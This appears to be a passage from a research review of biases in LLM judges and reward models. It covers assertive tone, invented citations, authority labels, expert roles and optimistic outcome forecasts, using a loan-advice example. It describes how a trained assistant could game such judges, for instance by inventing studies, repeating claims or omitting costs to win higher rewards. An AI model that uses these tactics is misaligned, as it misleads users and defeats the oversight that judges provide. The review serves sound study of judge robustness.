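Lee and colleagues also supplied a reference in their first test, so the reference alone can't explain why GPT-4o rejected so many hedged answers there. Their hedges were often stronger. One altered answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably take as a refusal to answer, whereas "I think" leaves the answer clear. The judges and answer lengths also differed. The pilot is another reason for caution, since a few badly built sentences produced a penalty of 35 points.

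### What a reference answer changes

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to know the subject, because it checks whether each answer agrees with the reference. A right answer therefore scores far above a wrong one, but two right answers are equally correct, so only style is left to separate them. This explains both the 1,276 and the 2. The reference was also a plain statement, which an assertive answer resembles more closely than a hedged one does. Datta and Baitalik accept that the judge may have been rewarding this resemblance. When both answers were wrong, neither resembled the reference and the judge usually declared a tie, which fits that explanation.

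When the judge has no reference, a confident wrong answer beats a hedged or plain right answer more often.

| Judge | Reference supplied? | Right answers that lose to a confident wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Datta and Baitalik) | Yes | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o (Lee and colleagues) | No | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Zhou and colleagues) | No | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B (Lee and colleagues) | No | 34% |
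| Prometheus-7B (Zhou and colleagues) | No | 68% |

The last four figures include only pairs that the judge got right before the wording changed. The studies used different questions and different judges, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from the missing reference. Giving one judge the same pairs with and without a reference would test this directly.

Confidence was a strong cue in Datta and Baitalik's results, and it looks weak only because the reference made correctness a much stronger one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons corresponds to a lead of nearly 6 points, which is the advantage confidence gave. Hedged right answers still beat assertive wrong ones by 1,277 to 2, so correctness must have added about 12 points. If the judge had to rely on its own knowledge and the lead for correctness fell to 3 points, the assertive wrong answer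 would usually win.

But instead of adding up points, the judge may compare correctness first and use tone only if it finds no difference, which would produce the same table. Tone would then never override a difference in correctness that the judge detects, however small. The two explanations lead to different predictions for answers that are only slightly better, but Datta and Baitalik's questions include no such answers. Under either explanation, tone decides the outcome when the judge detects no difference in correctness.

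Real advice rarely comes with a reference answer. A judge can work one out for the loan if it has both interest rates. Without those rates, and for much advice about careers and relationships, the choice is close to a tie.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models usually have no reference answer either, and they learn their preferences from human choices. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers and explained the scale in the prompt. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher number. They did this even for the worse answer of each pair, where a low number would have been more appropriate. When the better answer carried a low number (0 to 3) and the worse one a high number (7 to 10), the models preferred the worse answer much more often than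 they had without the numbers. A stated number is more explicit than tone, so these results may not apply to a word like "Undoubtedly".

Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after training on human preferences. Before this training, the assistants' stated confidence was spread over the scale, but afterward it was mostly high. In the researchers' own training runs, standard PPO generally made answers more accurate but made stated confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. They suggest that the reward models' preference for high stated confidence may cause this overconfidence, although the comparison doesn't prove it.

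*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models exaggerate preferences that people also have. It tested four reward models and three general-purpose judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, so traces of rewriting couldn't distinguish them. Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

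Over all five features, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4 per cent of the time. The reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. The models preferred lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people about them in only about 15 per cent of pairs, so people liked lists too. The padded version won 60.1 per cent of the time.

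Part of this comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train all four reward models, human raters chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one had it. A reward model can learn a consistent preference from such a slight majority. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

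Agreement with human taste justifies a preference for lists in a judge that predicts what people like, but does little to justify it in a judge that forecasts outcomes, because a borrower may enjoy reading a list and still end the year with the same bank balance. A list of steps could help someone carry out complicated advice, but repaying one loan hardly needs it. Vague advice may cause a different problem. "Managing debt carefully can improve your position" is hard to prove wrong, so a simulator is unlikely to predict that anything bad will follow from it.

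### Judges from late 2026

The models in these studies are from 2025 or earlier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared five newer judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The judges chose between two answers, and the cues covered nine of the biases that Ye and colleagues had collected. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed without any cue, which removes the noise that complicates the JudgeBiasBench results.

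The order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. However, the newer judges weren't more robust overall. Across twelve tests, they reacted wrongly to an average of 8.6 to 11.3 prompts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalized it, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. The tests could detect this because they padded both the better and the worse answers. JudgeBiasBench pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding would appear almost unaffected by length there. If judges also penalize padding when they forecast outcomes, they will predict a worse year for a borrower who receives the wordier version of the right advice. That would be as mistaken as predicting a better year, unless the extra words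 make people less likely to follow the advice.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. A typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent when Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The newer general-purpose judges reacted to tone at least as strongly as the older ones. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so tone overrode clarity rather than correctness. The rewriting may also have made the better answer less clear. Breaking the better answer's reasoning instead lowered the probability that a typical model assigned to that answer by 0.83, so these models respond strongly to serious flaws.

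In most tests of the typed decision models, cues reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts to which a model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. The odds of a reversal roughly halved with each further 0.1 of probability. This fits the idea that a cue adds a bonus to an answer, which matters most when the other answer's lead is small. Emotional tone and a citation attached to the better answer were exceptions and reversed even confident verdicts.

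A cue can also change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. For four of the cues, including emotional tone, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 per cent of prompts. A developer who counts only reversed verdicts would miss these changes, but they would affect an assistant trained on the probabilities.

Lukassen and colleagues didn't test assertiveness or formatting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate for assertiveness is some reason to expect low rates in its successors, but the reversal for length shows that such expectations can be wrong.

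### When nobody can check the advice

Breaking ties by tone doesn't necessarily make a judge less accurate. Suppose it compares 100 pairs of recommendations, each with one right and one wrong, and can tell which is right in 40 pairs. If tone is unrelated to correctness, choosing the more confident recommendation in the other 60 gives about 30 more right choices, for a total of about 70, the same as tossing a coin for those 60 would give.

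The result changes if the better assistant is also more cautious. If every right answer is hedged and every wrong one is confident, the judge is right only 40 times, even though it never ignores a difference in correctness it can see. This effect probably contributed to GPT-4o's loss to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

Tie-breaking is a greater concern in training because the judge breaks ties in the same direction every time. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an assistant writes eight answers that all recommend repaying the loan, and the judge gives the four confident ones 0.71 and the four hedged ones 0.70. After this adjustment, the confident answers count as +1 and the hedged ones as −1, as they would if the scores had been 0.9 and 0.5. If some answers had recommended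 keeping the loan and received much lower scores, the standard deviation would be larger and tone would hardly matter. Tone therefore has the most influence when the judge rates the answers equally on substance.

Two equally correct answers can lead to different outcomes, because people may follow one more often than the other. If people follow assertive advice more often, a judge forecasting outcomes could be right to prefer the assertive version of correct advice in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, but it should prefer the hedged version of wrong advice. GPT-4o-mini chose the assertive version of a wrong answer 116 times and the hedged version 30 times. This isn't a mistake about outcomes, because it was asked which answer was more correct, not which would do less harm. Repeating the comparison with the question about harm would be a simple test of whether this preference carries over to outcome forecasts.

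Such a test still wouldn't measure the size of the effect, because a pairwise result shows only how consistently a judge prefers confident advice. Datta and Baitalik's pointwise test can't measure it either. It allowed only "correct" or "incorrect", so a judge could mark both versions correct even if it would rate one slightly higher. Measuring the size requires a forecast in dollars, since a judge that always prefers the confident version might predict 5 dollars more for the borrower or 180 dollars more.

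## Do citations and credentials change what judges believe?

A judge can't ignore an appeal to authority in the way it can ignore bold type, because the appeal may include a factual claim that would matter if it were true. Suppose an assistant advises a borrower to keep a loan. Adding "undoubtedly" only makes the advice sound surer. But if the assistant adds an invented citation, such as "Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) found that lenders charge 8 per cent on average for early repayment", it is claiming that somebody collected evidence and got that result. If that were true, the fee could make repaying the loan a mistake.

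How far an appeal to authority should change a forecast depends on what lies behind it.

| Kind of authority | Loan example | What it is worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real source that supports the claim | The user's loan agreement, quoted correctly, says that early repayment is free | A great deal |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | A genuine paper on foreign mortgages, cited to show that this loan carries a fee | Little or nothing |
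| Invented source | "Lindqvist and colleagues (2023)" | Nothing |
| Bare label | "Written by a debt expert" | Depends on how often such labels are true |

A judge that works only from the prompt often can't tell which kind of citation it is reading. The Lindqvist study looks like any other reference, so the judge has to rely on how plausible it sounds.

### True and false claims with real and invented citations

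In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a test that pairs both true and false claims with both real and invented citations, and also presents each claim without a citation. It contains 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and 220,564 prompts. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, used the correct label for each claim to check whether the reply was wrong.

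Invented citations made all seven models do worse on true claims. The table gives error rates from a sample of 15,000 prompts.

| Model | True claim, invented citation | Change from no citation (points) | False claim, no citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | 39.9% | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
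| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | 17.0% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | 11.2% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | 21.5% | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | 42.2% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | 19.4% | No clear change |

In Khurana and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation than on true claims with an invented citation. This contradicts the paper's statement that the second condition was the worst for every model.

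They also describe the effect as deference to authority, which is hard to square with the table. A model that deferred to citations would accept more claims of both kinds, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. None of the seven does this. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku became more sceptical of true and false claims alike, as if the citation were a warning sign. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 got worse at both, which looks more like distraction. (Some of the extra errors on true claims may not be denials. The scoring has only two labels, so it can't separate a model that rejects the claim from one that merely says it can't find the study.)

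The effect of citations depends heavily on the subject of the claim. With invented citations, error rates on true general-knowledge claims were between 35 and 78 per cent, depending on the model, while legal claims were barely affected. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. But "real" here means only that the publication exists, so this result doesn't establish that models can't tell real sources from invented ones. Half of all the citations come from a different field than the claim, and the general-knowledge claims had no academic sources of their own, so Khurana and colleagues borrowed references from science, law and medicine. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7 per cent with legal citations and 36 per cent with citations from other fields. AuthorityBench therefore provides a good deal of evidence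 about invented and irrelevant sources, but very little about real sources that support the claim.

The journal's prestige made almost no difference, but the position of the citation did. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the least harmful format for six.

### When only the wrong answer has a source

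AuthorityBench shows a model one claim at a time, but invented sources do seem persuasive when a pairwise judge compares a cited answer with an uncited one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model add made-up studies to wrong answers. In separate tests, they gave wrong answers an assertive tone or professional formatting. Each test had 500 pairs, and the judges had no reference answer. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

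| Judge | Invented citation | Assertive tone | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Gemma 4 did no better than chance in the test with invented citations. Yin and colleagues report no results for the unaltered answers, and they weakened the right answers as well as adding citations to the wrong ones, so we can't attribute every error to the citations. But the citation and tone tests draw on the same collection of questions, and the tone test also weakened the right answers by hedging them. Hard questions are therefore unlikely to explain why Claude Opus made 106 errors in the citation test and 5 in the tone test.

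This is far more than in JudgeBiasBench, where authority cues reversed only 3.1 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. One reason may be that the answers are short. In an example from Yin and colleagues, about a phone left charging past 100 per cent, the right answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer is that phones die, with a claim that Sokolov and colleagues documented this in 2021. Each answer is a single sentence, and only the wrong one includes any evidence.

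Some of the errors may also have less to do with authority than they seem to. One question is what link Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The right answer is that vaccines do not cause autism, and the wrong one is that the paper documented such a link. Claude Opus chose the wrong answer. When it reviewed that choice, it identified the paper as fraudulent and retracted but kept its verdict, on the ground that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

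### Labels without sources

A label naming a text's source can change a judge's choice even when the judge has no way to check it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with 100 pairs of explanations written for lay readers and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence below each pair attributed each text to a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first explanation 62 per cent of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, but 44 per cent of the time after the swap.

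| Label preferred, and over what | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The order is expert, human, language model, unknown. A shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts, and even if only those four changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The order of the lower three labels is believable because all twelve comparisons between them point in the same direction. The place of "expert" at the top is less secure because no judge compared an expert with an ordinary human. It rests on 18 being larger than 7 for one judge on one kind of text.

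Preferring the expert may be reasonable, since the prompt states the label as a fact and experts do give better explanations on average. The written reasons are harder to defend, because none of them mentioned a label. The reasons given were clarity, fluency or completeness.

A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), qualifies that last result. It tested six judges with added labels such as "educated" and "uneducated". Swapping those two labels shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts on stories by 74 points. The swap can't show whether "educated" raises scores or "uneducated" lowers them, but Xu and colleagues found that adverse cues affect scores more than favourable ones, so the "uneducated" label may account for most of the shift. Four judges mentioned the education label in at most 7 per cent of their reasons. When judging explanations, however,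 Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in 58 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 76 per cent.

The same two judges also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25 and 46 per cent of the reasons they gave for their verdicts on the explanations, but those verdicts showed essentially no preference for either group. A label can also influence a judge that never mentions it, so reading the reasons is a poor way to find out whether a credential has influenced a forecast.

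### Expert roles in a conversation

Developers sometimes have several judges discuss an answer and give one of them an impressive role. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two agents that spent twelve turns discussing which of two texts was better. One agent had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine roles in three groups: formal position (such as judge or foreman), personal standing (such as leader or mentor) and expertise (specialist, expert or attorney). The study measured influence by how far the public agent moved toward the verdict the other agent gave on its first turn.

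Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and personal standing carry more weight than formal position. GPT-4o's results on one of the two sets of texts fit this conclusion, as agreement rose by about 8 points for experts and about 2 for holders of formal positions by the fourth turn. DeepSeek R1's results don't fit it well, since agreement rose by between 8 and 12 points for every group and experts had no advantage.

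In their other, more informative experiment, Choi and colleagues took finished conversations between two public agents and relabelled the second speaker as an "Expert", changing nothing else. GPT-4o's agents began in agreement on 91 per cent of the texts when both speakers were members of the public, and on 65 per cent when the second was an "Expert". The title changed the verdicts of the agent that held it, making it less likely to agree with the other agent. Choi and colleagues therefore attribute the influence of experts mainly to stubbornness, because the expert keeps its verdict while the public agent is flexible enough to change.

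Even that movement may have little to do with the title. Between the first and fourth turns, agreement rose by 7.5 points when both agents were members of the public and by 5 when one was an expert. For a panel of judges that forecasts the borrower's year, the risk is that the "financial expert" forecast prevails because it doesn't change, even if the arithmetic behind it is no better.

### Evidence that models ignore scientific style

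Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found almost the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, contentious questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave them two passages from real web pages with opposite answers. Then they edited one passage and recorded how often the model gave that passage's answer. As a control, they appended "Thanks for reading!" to the text.

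Compared with that control, adding scientific references had no effect or a slightly negative one, and a technical or more objective style didn't help. Adding an opening sentence to state which question the text was about helped a lot. The models chose by relevance and largely ignored features that people treat as signs of credibility. When Wan and colleagues asked models directly to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings were only weakly related to which passages won. Quality scores may therefore be a poor guide to what changes a model's conclusions, which is some support for testing forecasts separately.

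The conflict with the other studies could come from the task, the model or the cue.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why the results differ. Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text, and the passages averaged 365 words and contained arguments and often data, so a few added references can't contribute much. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the wrong answers contained only the claim and its supposed source. This suggests that authority would matter most when the judge has little else to go on, much as tone does when two answers are equally correct. This is an inference across studies, since nobody has given the same models both tasks.

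Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, come closest to such a test with newer models, and their results are consistent with this. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, so the named source was the only basis for choosing. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without, and 11 preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

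In this one task, academic titles had only a weak effect, institutions had a clear one, and repetition had a stronger effect than either. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models switched from the government's table to the user's, although the second copy added no information. An assistant could exploit this by stating the early-repayment fee in three different paragraphs.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) provides the best evidence that models differ, because it tested 13 models on identical scenarios. In each scenario, two sources disagree, and the prompt reports how often each has been right before. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far each model's choice followed the better one. GPT-6 Sol switched every time, a shift of 100 points. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by 33 points, GPT-5.4 by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B by none, yet all four identified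 the source with the better record at least 98 per cent of the time. So we can't predict what a current judge will do from the lack of any effect in Wan and colleagues' models, or from a large effect in another current judge.

Relying on a track record is sensible when the record is genuine, as it was in these scenarios. But it might also make GPT-6 Sol the easiest of the four to mislead with an invented record, such as "this adviser has been right in 19 cases out of 20".

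### What an invented study does to the loan forecast

Tone affects the borrower only through the follow rate. A study about fees is different because, if the judge believes it, it changes what happens to a borrower who repays. With no fee, repaying the loan gains 600 dollars. A fee of 8 per cent would cost 800 dollars and turn the gain into a loss of 200. If the judge puts the chance of such a fee at $q$, its forecast of the gain from repaying is

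$$600 - 800q$$

The forecast favours keeping the loan when the chance is above 75 per cent. Changing the follow rate cannot cause this reversal, because it only makes an effect larger or smaller.

How much should the citation raise $q$? By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fee should change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{citation} \mid \text{fee})}{P(\text{citation} \mid \text{no fee})}$$

Suppose the user hasn't mentioned the terms of the loan and the judge starts with $q$ at 10 per cent, which gives a forecast of 520 dollars. If this assistant is three times as likely to cite such a study when there is a fee, $q$ should rise to 25 per cent and the forecast should fall to 400 dollars. If the assistant invents studies just as readily whether or not there is a fee, neither number should change. A judge that accepts the study without question might put $q$ at 90 per cent and predict that repaying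 loses 120 dollars.

The effect on users can run in the opposite direction. Suppose the study raises the follow rate of the advice to keep the loan from 60 to 80 per cent, as a confident tone did in the earlier example. There is in fact no fee, so the average loss again rises from 360 to 480 dollars. The credulous judge forecasts a loss of 312 dollars without the study and a gain of 96 with it. It credits the assistant with an improvement of 408 dollars for an invention that costs the average user 120. (If users trust wrong advice less when it comes with sources, as one experiment found, the study might do less harm, but the judge's forecast would still be wrong.)

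A judge that reacts to citations as Llama 3.1 8B or Claude Haiku 4.5 did might disregard the Lindqvist study, but it might also mark down correct advice to repay because the assistant cited an unfamiliar reference.

Nobody in these studies asked a judge to predict an outcome, so the size of the effect on forecasts is unknown. The sentence about Lindqvist adds both a claim and a source, so a matched pair can't separate their effects. Researchers would need one version of the advice that doesn't mention fees, one that asserts the 8 per cent fee and one that attributes the same figure to the study. The difference between the judge's predictions for the last two is the effect of the citation. As with tone, any effect on the predicted gain from repaying is bias if it remains when the prompt includes the loan agreement.

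## Do outcome forecasts lean favourable and shift with wording?

No study appears to have changed only the style of a piece of advice and measured how much a judge's predicted outcome changed. The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested whether models' probabilities are consistent and whether simulated users behave like real ones, and in one case reviewers scored research ideas before and after someone carried them out. Much of this work concerns forecasts that are too favourable about everything, which is a different error from carry-over.

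To separate the two errors, let $F(a)$ be the true average outcome of advice $a$. Let $g$ be an error that the judge adds to every forecast, and $h(a)$ an error that depends on how the advice is presented. The forecast is then

$$\hat F(a) = F(a) + g + h(a)$$

and the predicted difference between two versions of the advice is

$$\hat F(a) - \hat F(a') = F(a) - F(a') + h(a) - h(a')$$

The general error $g$ cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example, the right advice leaves the average borrower 480 dollars ahead if it is confident and 360 if it is hedged. A judge that adds 200 dollars to every forecast predicts 680 and 560, so the difference is still the correct 120 dollars. If the judge instead adds 180 dollars only to confident advice, the predicted difference grows to 300 dollars.

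Training with either the Bradley–Terry formula or GRPO depends mostly on differences between answers' scores. Under GRPO, even a judge that doubled every forecast would have the same effect on the assistant as an accurate one. A bias shared by all forecasts matters more when a developer compares them with a fixed standard. Suppose a system withholds any advice that is predicted to leave users worse off. The confident version of the wrong advice costs the average borrower 480 dollars, but a judge that adds 500 dollars to every forecast would predict a gain of 20 dollars, so the system would not withhold it.

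### Asking about success and asking about failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether models' probabilities lean towards good outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios with uncertain endings. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material before an exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student doesn't pass. The two estimates should add up to 100. With $P^+$ for the estimate of success and $P^-$ for the estimate of failure, the measure is

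$$\text{Skew} = P^+ - (100 - P^-)$$

For the exam, GPT-5.4 put the chance of passing at 72 and the chance of failing at 20, which gives a Skew of 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. Its average Skew over all the scenarios was +10.0.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models they tested are optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although its smaller Haiku 4.5 scores +6.1. The language of the prompt affected Skew much less than the choice of model did.

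These labels are stronger than the formula justifies. It is the same as $P^+ + P^- - 100$, which doesn't change if the two estimates swap places. A model that gave the student a 20 per cent chance of passing and a 72 per cent chance of failing would also score −8. Skew therefore shows only whether the two estimates add up to more or less than 100, not which outcome a model favours. The table gives the separate estimates for six of the models, and its last column averages the chance of success implied by the two questions.

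| Model | Estimated chance of success | Estimated chance of failure | Skew | Chance of success from both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

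(These figures come from a smaller set of runs, and some Skews differ slightly from the sum because of rounding.)

GPT-5.4-mini gives both success and failure a better than even chance, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflation of both estimates rather than optimism. When the questions about success and failure count equally, all six models put the chance of success between 46 and 51 per cent, with the "optimistic" Haiku and the "pessimistic" Sonnet both at 47. The researchers chose invented scenarios with no calculable answer, so the true chances are unknown. OptimismBench therefore measures inconsistency rather than accuracy, and is weak evidence that forecasts lean favourable.

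The inconsistency still matters for a judge that predicts outcomes. A developer who asks GPT-5.4-mini how likely users are to end up better off can expect an average answer of about 57 per cent on questions like these. If the developer instead asks how likely users are to end up no better off, the average answer implies only about a 44 per cent chance that they end up better off. When the judge answers the same question about every piece of advice, most of this error affects all the forecasts similarly and cancels when they are compared. This is conjecture, but the error might not cancel in a free-form forecast, where the judge decides which events to consider. After "you will certainly come out ahead", it may estimate the chance that the plan works, but after a hedge that mentions a risk, it may estimate the chance that the plan fails. A model that overrates whichever outcome it is considering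 would then favour the confident version, even though the inconsistency itself has nothing to do with tone.

### How post-training changes the inconsistency

Post-training is the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the assistants made from them to see whether post-training affects Skew. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs.

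A fall in skew didn't always make a model more consistent. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, which is almost perfectly consistent, but Qwen3-1.7B moved further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4. The Gemma and Mistral results come from one pair each. Skew rose by 53.5 points in the Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 in the Mistral pair, where the base model gave usable answers only 11 per cent of the time. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers around 60 per cent of the time.

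Cho and Koshiyama suggest, but haven't tested, that the families differ because Qwen's training rewards truthfulness more and Llama's rewards helpfulness more. Whatever the cause, a developer who replaces one judge with another may see predicted outcomes rise or fall even though nothing has changed for users.

### One added sentence

Small changes in how a case is described can shift forecasts substantially. Cho and Koshiyama added either one encouraging or one discouraging sentence to their scenarios. For a start-up, the encouraging sentence said that several customers had stayed for more than one contract, and the discouraging one said that expenses were growing almost as fast as revenue. Forecasts for the two versions differed by an average of 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

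Such sentences are evidence rather than surface cues, because a start-up that keeps its customers is more likely to survive. But they show how much an assistant might gain by choosing what to mention. Advice to keep the loan could include the true sentence "Your savings give you a comfortable cushion" and leave out what the loan costs. If the user has already mentioned the savings, the sentence adds no information, and a forecast that becomes more favourable because of it is biased. Cho and Koshiyama didn't test repeated facts of this kind.

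The encouraging sentences about the start-up raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and the discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in quality scores, where adverse cues had a much larger effect than favourable ones. The results may not conflict, because nobody checked that the encouraging and discouraging sentences were equally strong evidence. But they are a reason not to assume that forecasts react to cues as quality scores do.

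OptimismBench also tested a change that was closer to pure rewording. The researchers presented the scenario as being about "a person", "you" or a close friend who wants advice, and the estimates of the two models they tested moved by less than 2 points. This is mildly reassuring, but they varied who the scenario was about, not how confident any advice in it sounded.

Another test suggests that models often move a forecast in the wrong direction when given new information. It presented evidence in steps that should have moved the estimate steadily up or steadily down. In English, five models moved their estimates the wrong way in 28 to 33 per cent of comparisons. Anyone testing the effect of tone would need enough questions to average out such errors, because they, rather than the tone, may be why a forecast changes after a rewording.

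### Stated base rates and a warning

The inconsistency disappeared in 15 control items where the scenario either stated a rate, such as a 25 per cent chance of admission to a graduate programme, or required a simple calculation, such as the chance of two heads in a row. Every model returned the right value. This fits the view that models show little bias when the prompt contains the relevant facts, although repeating a stated rate is much easier than predicting how a borrower's year will go.

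A general tilt may not cancel when answers are compared if it appears only when the outcome is uncertain, because the error then won't be the same for every answer. As an invented example, suppose a judge overrates the chance of success by 10 points when neither the user nor the assistant has given the interest rates, but makes no such error when either has. An answer that quotes the rates and does the calculation gets an accurate forecast, while one that only recommends "managing the debt carefully" gets 10 extra points. A judge that doesn't favour any particular tone could therefore still reward vague advice, though no experiment has tested this.

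Cho and Koshiyama also tried warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and telling it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0. Comparing this fall with the model's Skew of +10, they conclude that the warning removes only about a third of the bias. But the two quantities are different. If a model followed the warning by lowering its estimates of success and raising its estimates of failure by the same amount, its forecasts would be more pessimistic but its Skew would still be +10. The test shows that a warning can change the estimates, but not that it makes them more consistent or accurate.

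### The same model asked for a recommendation

In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. For six of the seven models, the two scores added up to between 13 and 70 points less than 100. Llama 3.3-70B had the largest shortfall, although its probabilities in the main test added up to 13 points more than 100.

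Cho and Koshiyama describe the low totals as caution, but the totals could also mean that the models did not strongly support either option. Either way, a judge's errors in assessing a recommendation are a poor guide to its errors in estimating a probability.

### Simulated users and recorded behaviour

Records of what people did are a better test than consistency, because they can show whether a forecast was wrong and in which direction. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A model reads a user's history and predicts what the user does next, for example whether they like a video, buy a product or complain to customer service.

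Real users took a positive action, such as a like or a purchase, less than 10 per cent of the time. Models including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by "40-60%". The paper doesn't make clear whether this means per cent or percentage points. If the true rate were 8 per cent, the models would predict at most 13 per cent if the figure means per cent, and at least 48 per cent if it means percentage points.

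An overestimate of this kind favours the platform, not the user. In an outcome forecast, it would raise the predicted chance that the user follows the advice. Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers follow some advice and the simulator predicts 90 per cent. The predicted gain from right advice rises from 360 to 540 dollars, but the predicted loss from wrong advice rises too. Simulated users who follow advice too often therefore make forecasts more favourable overall only if most of the advice is right.

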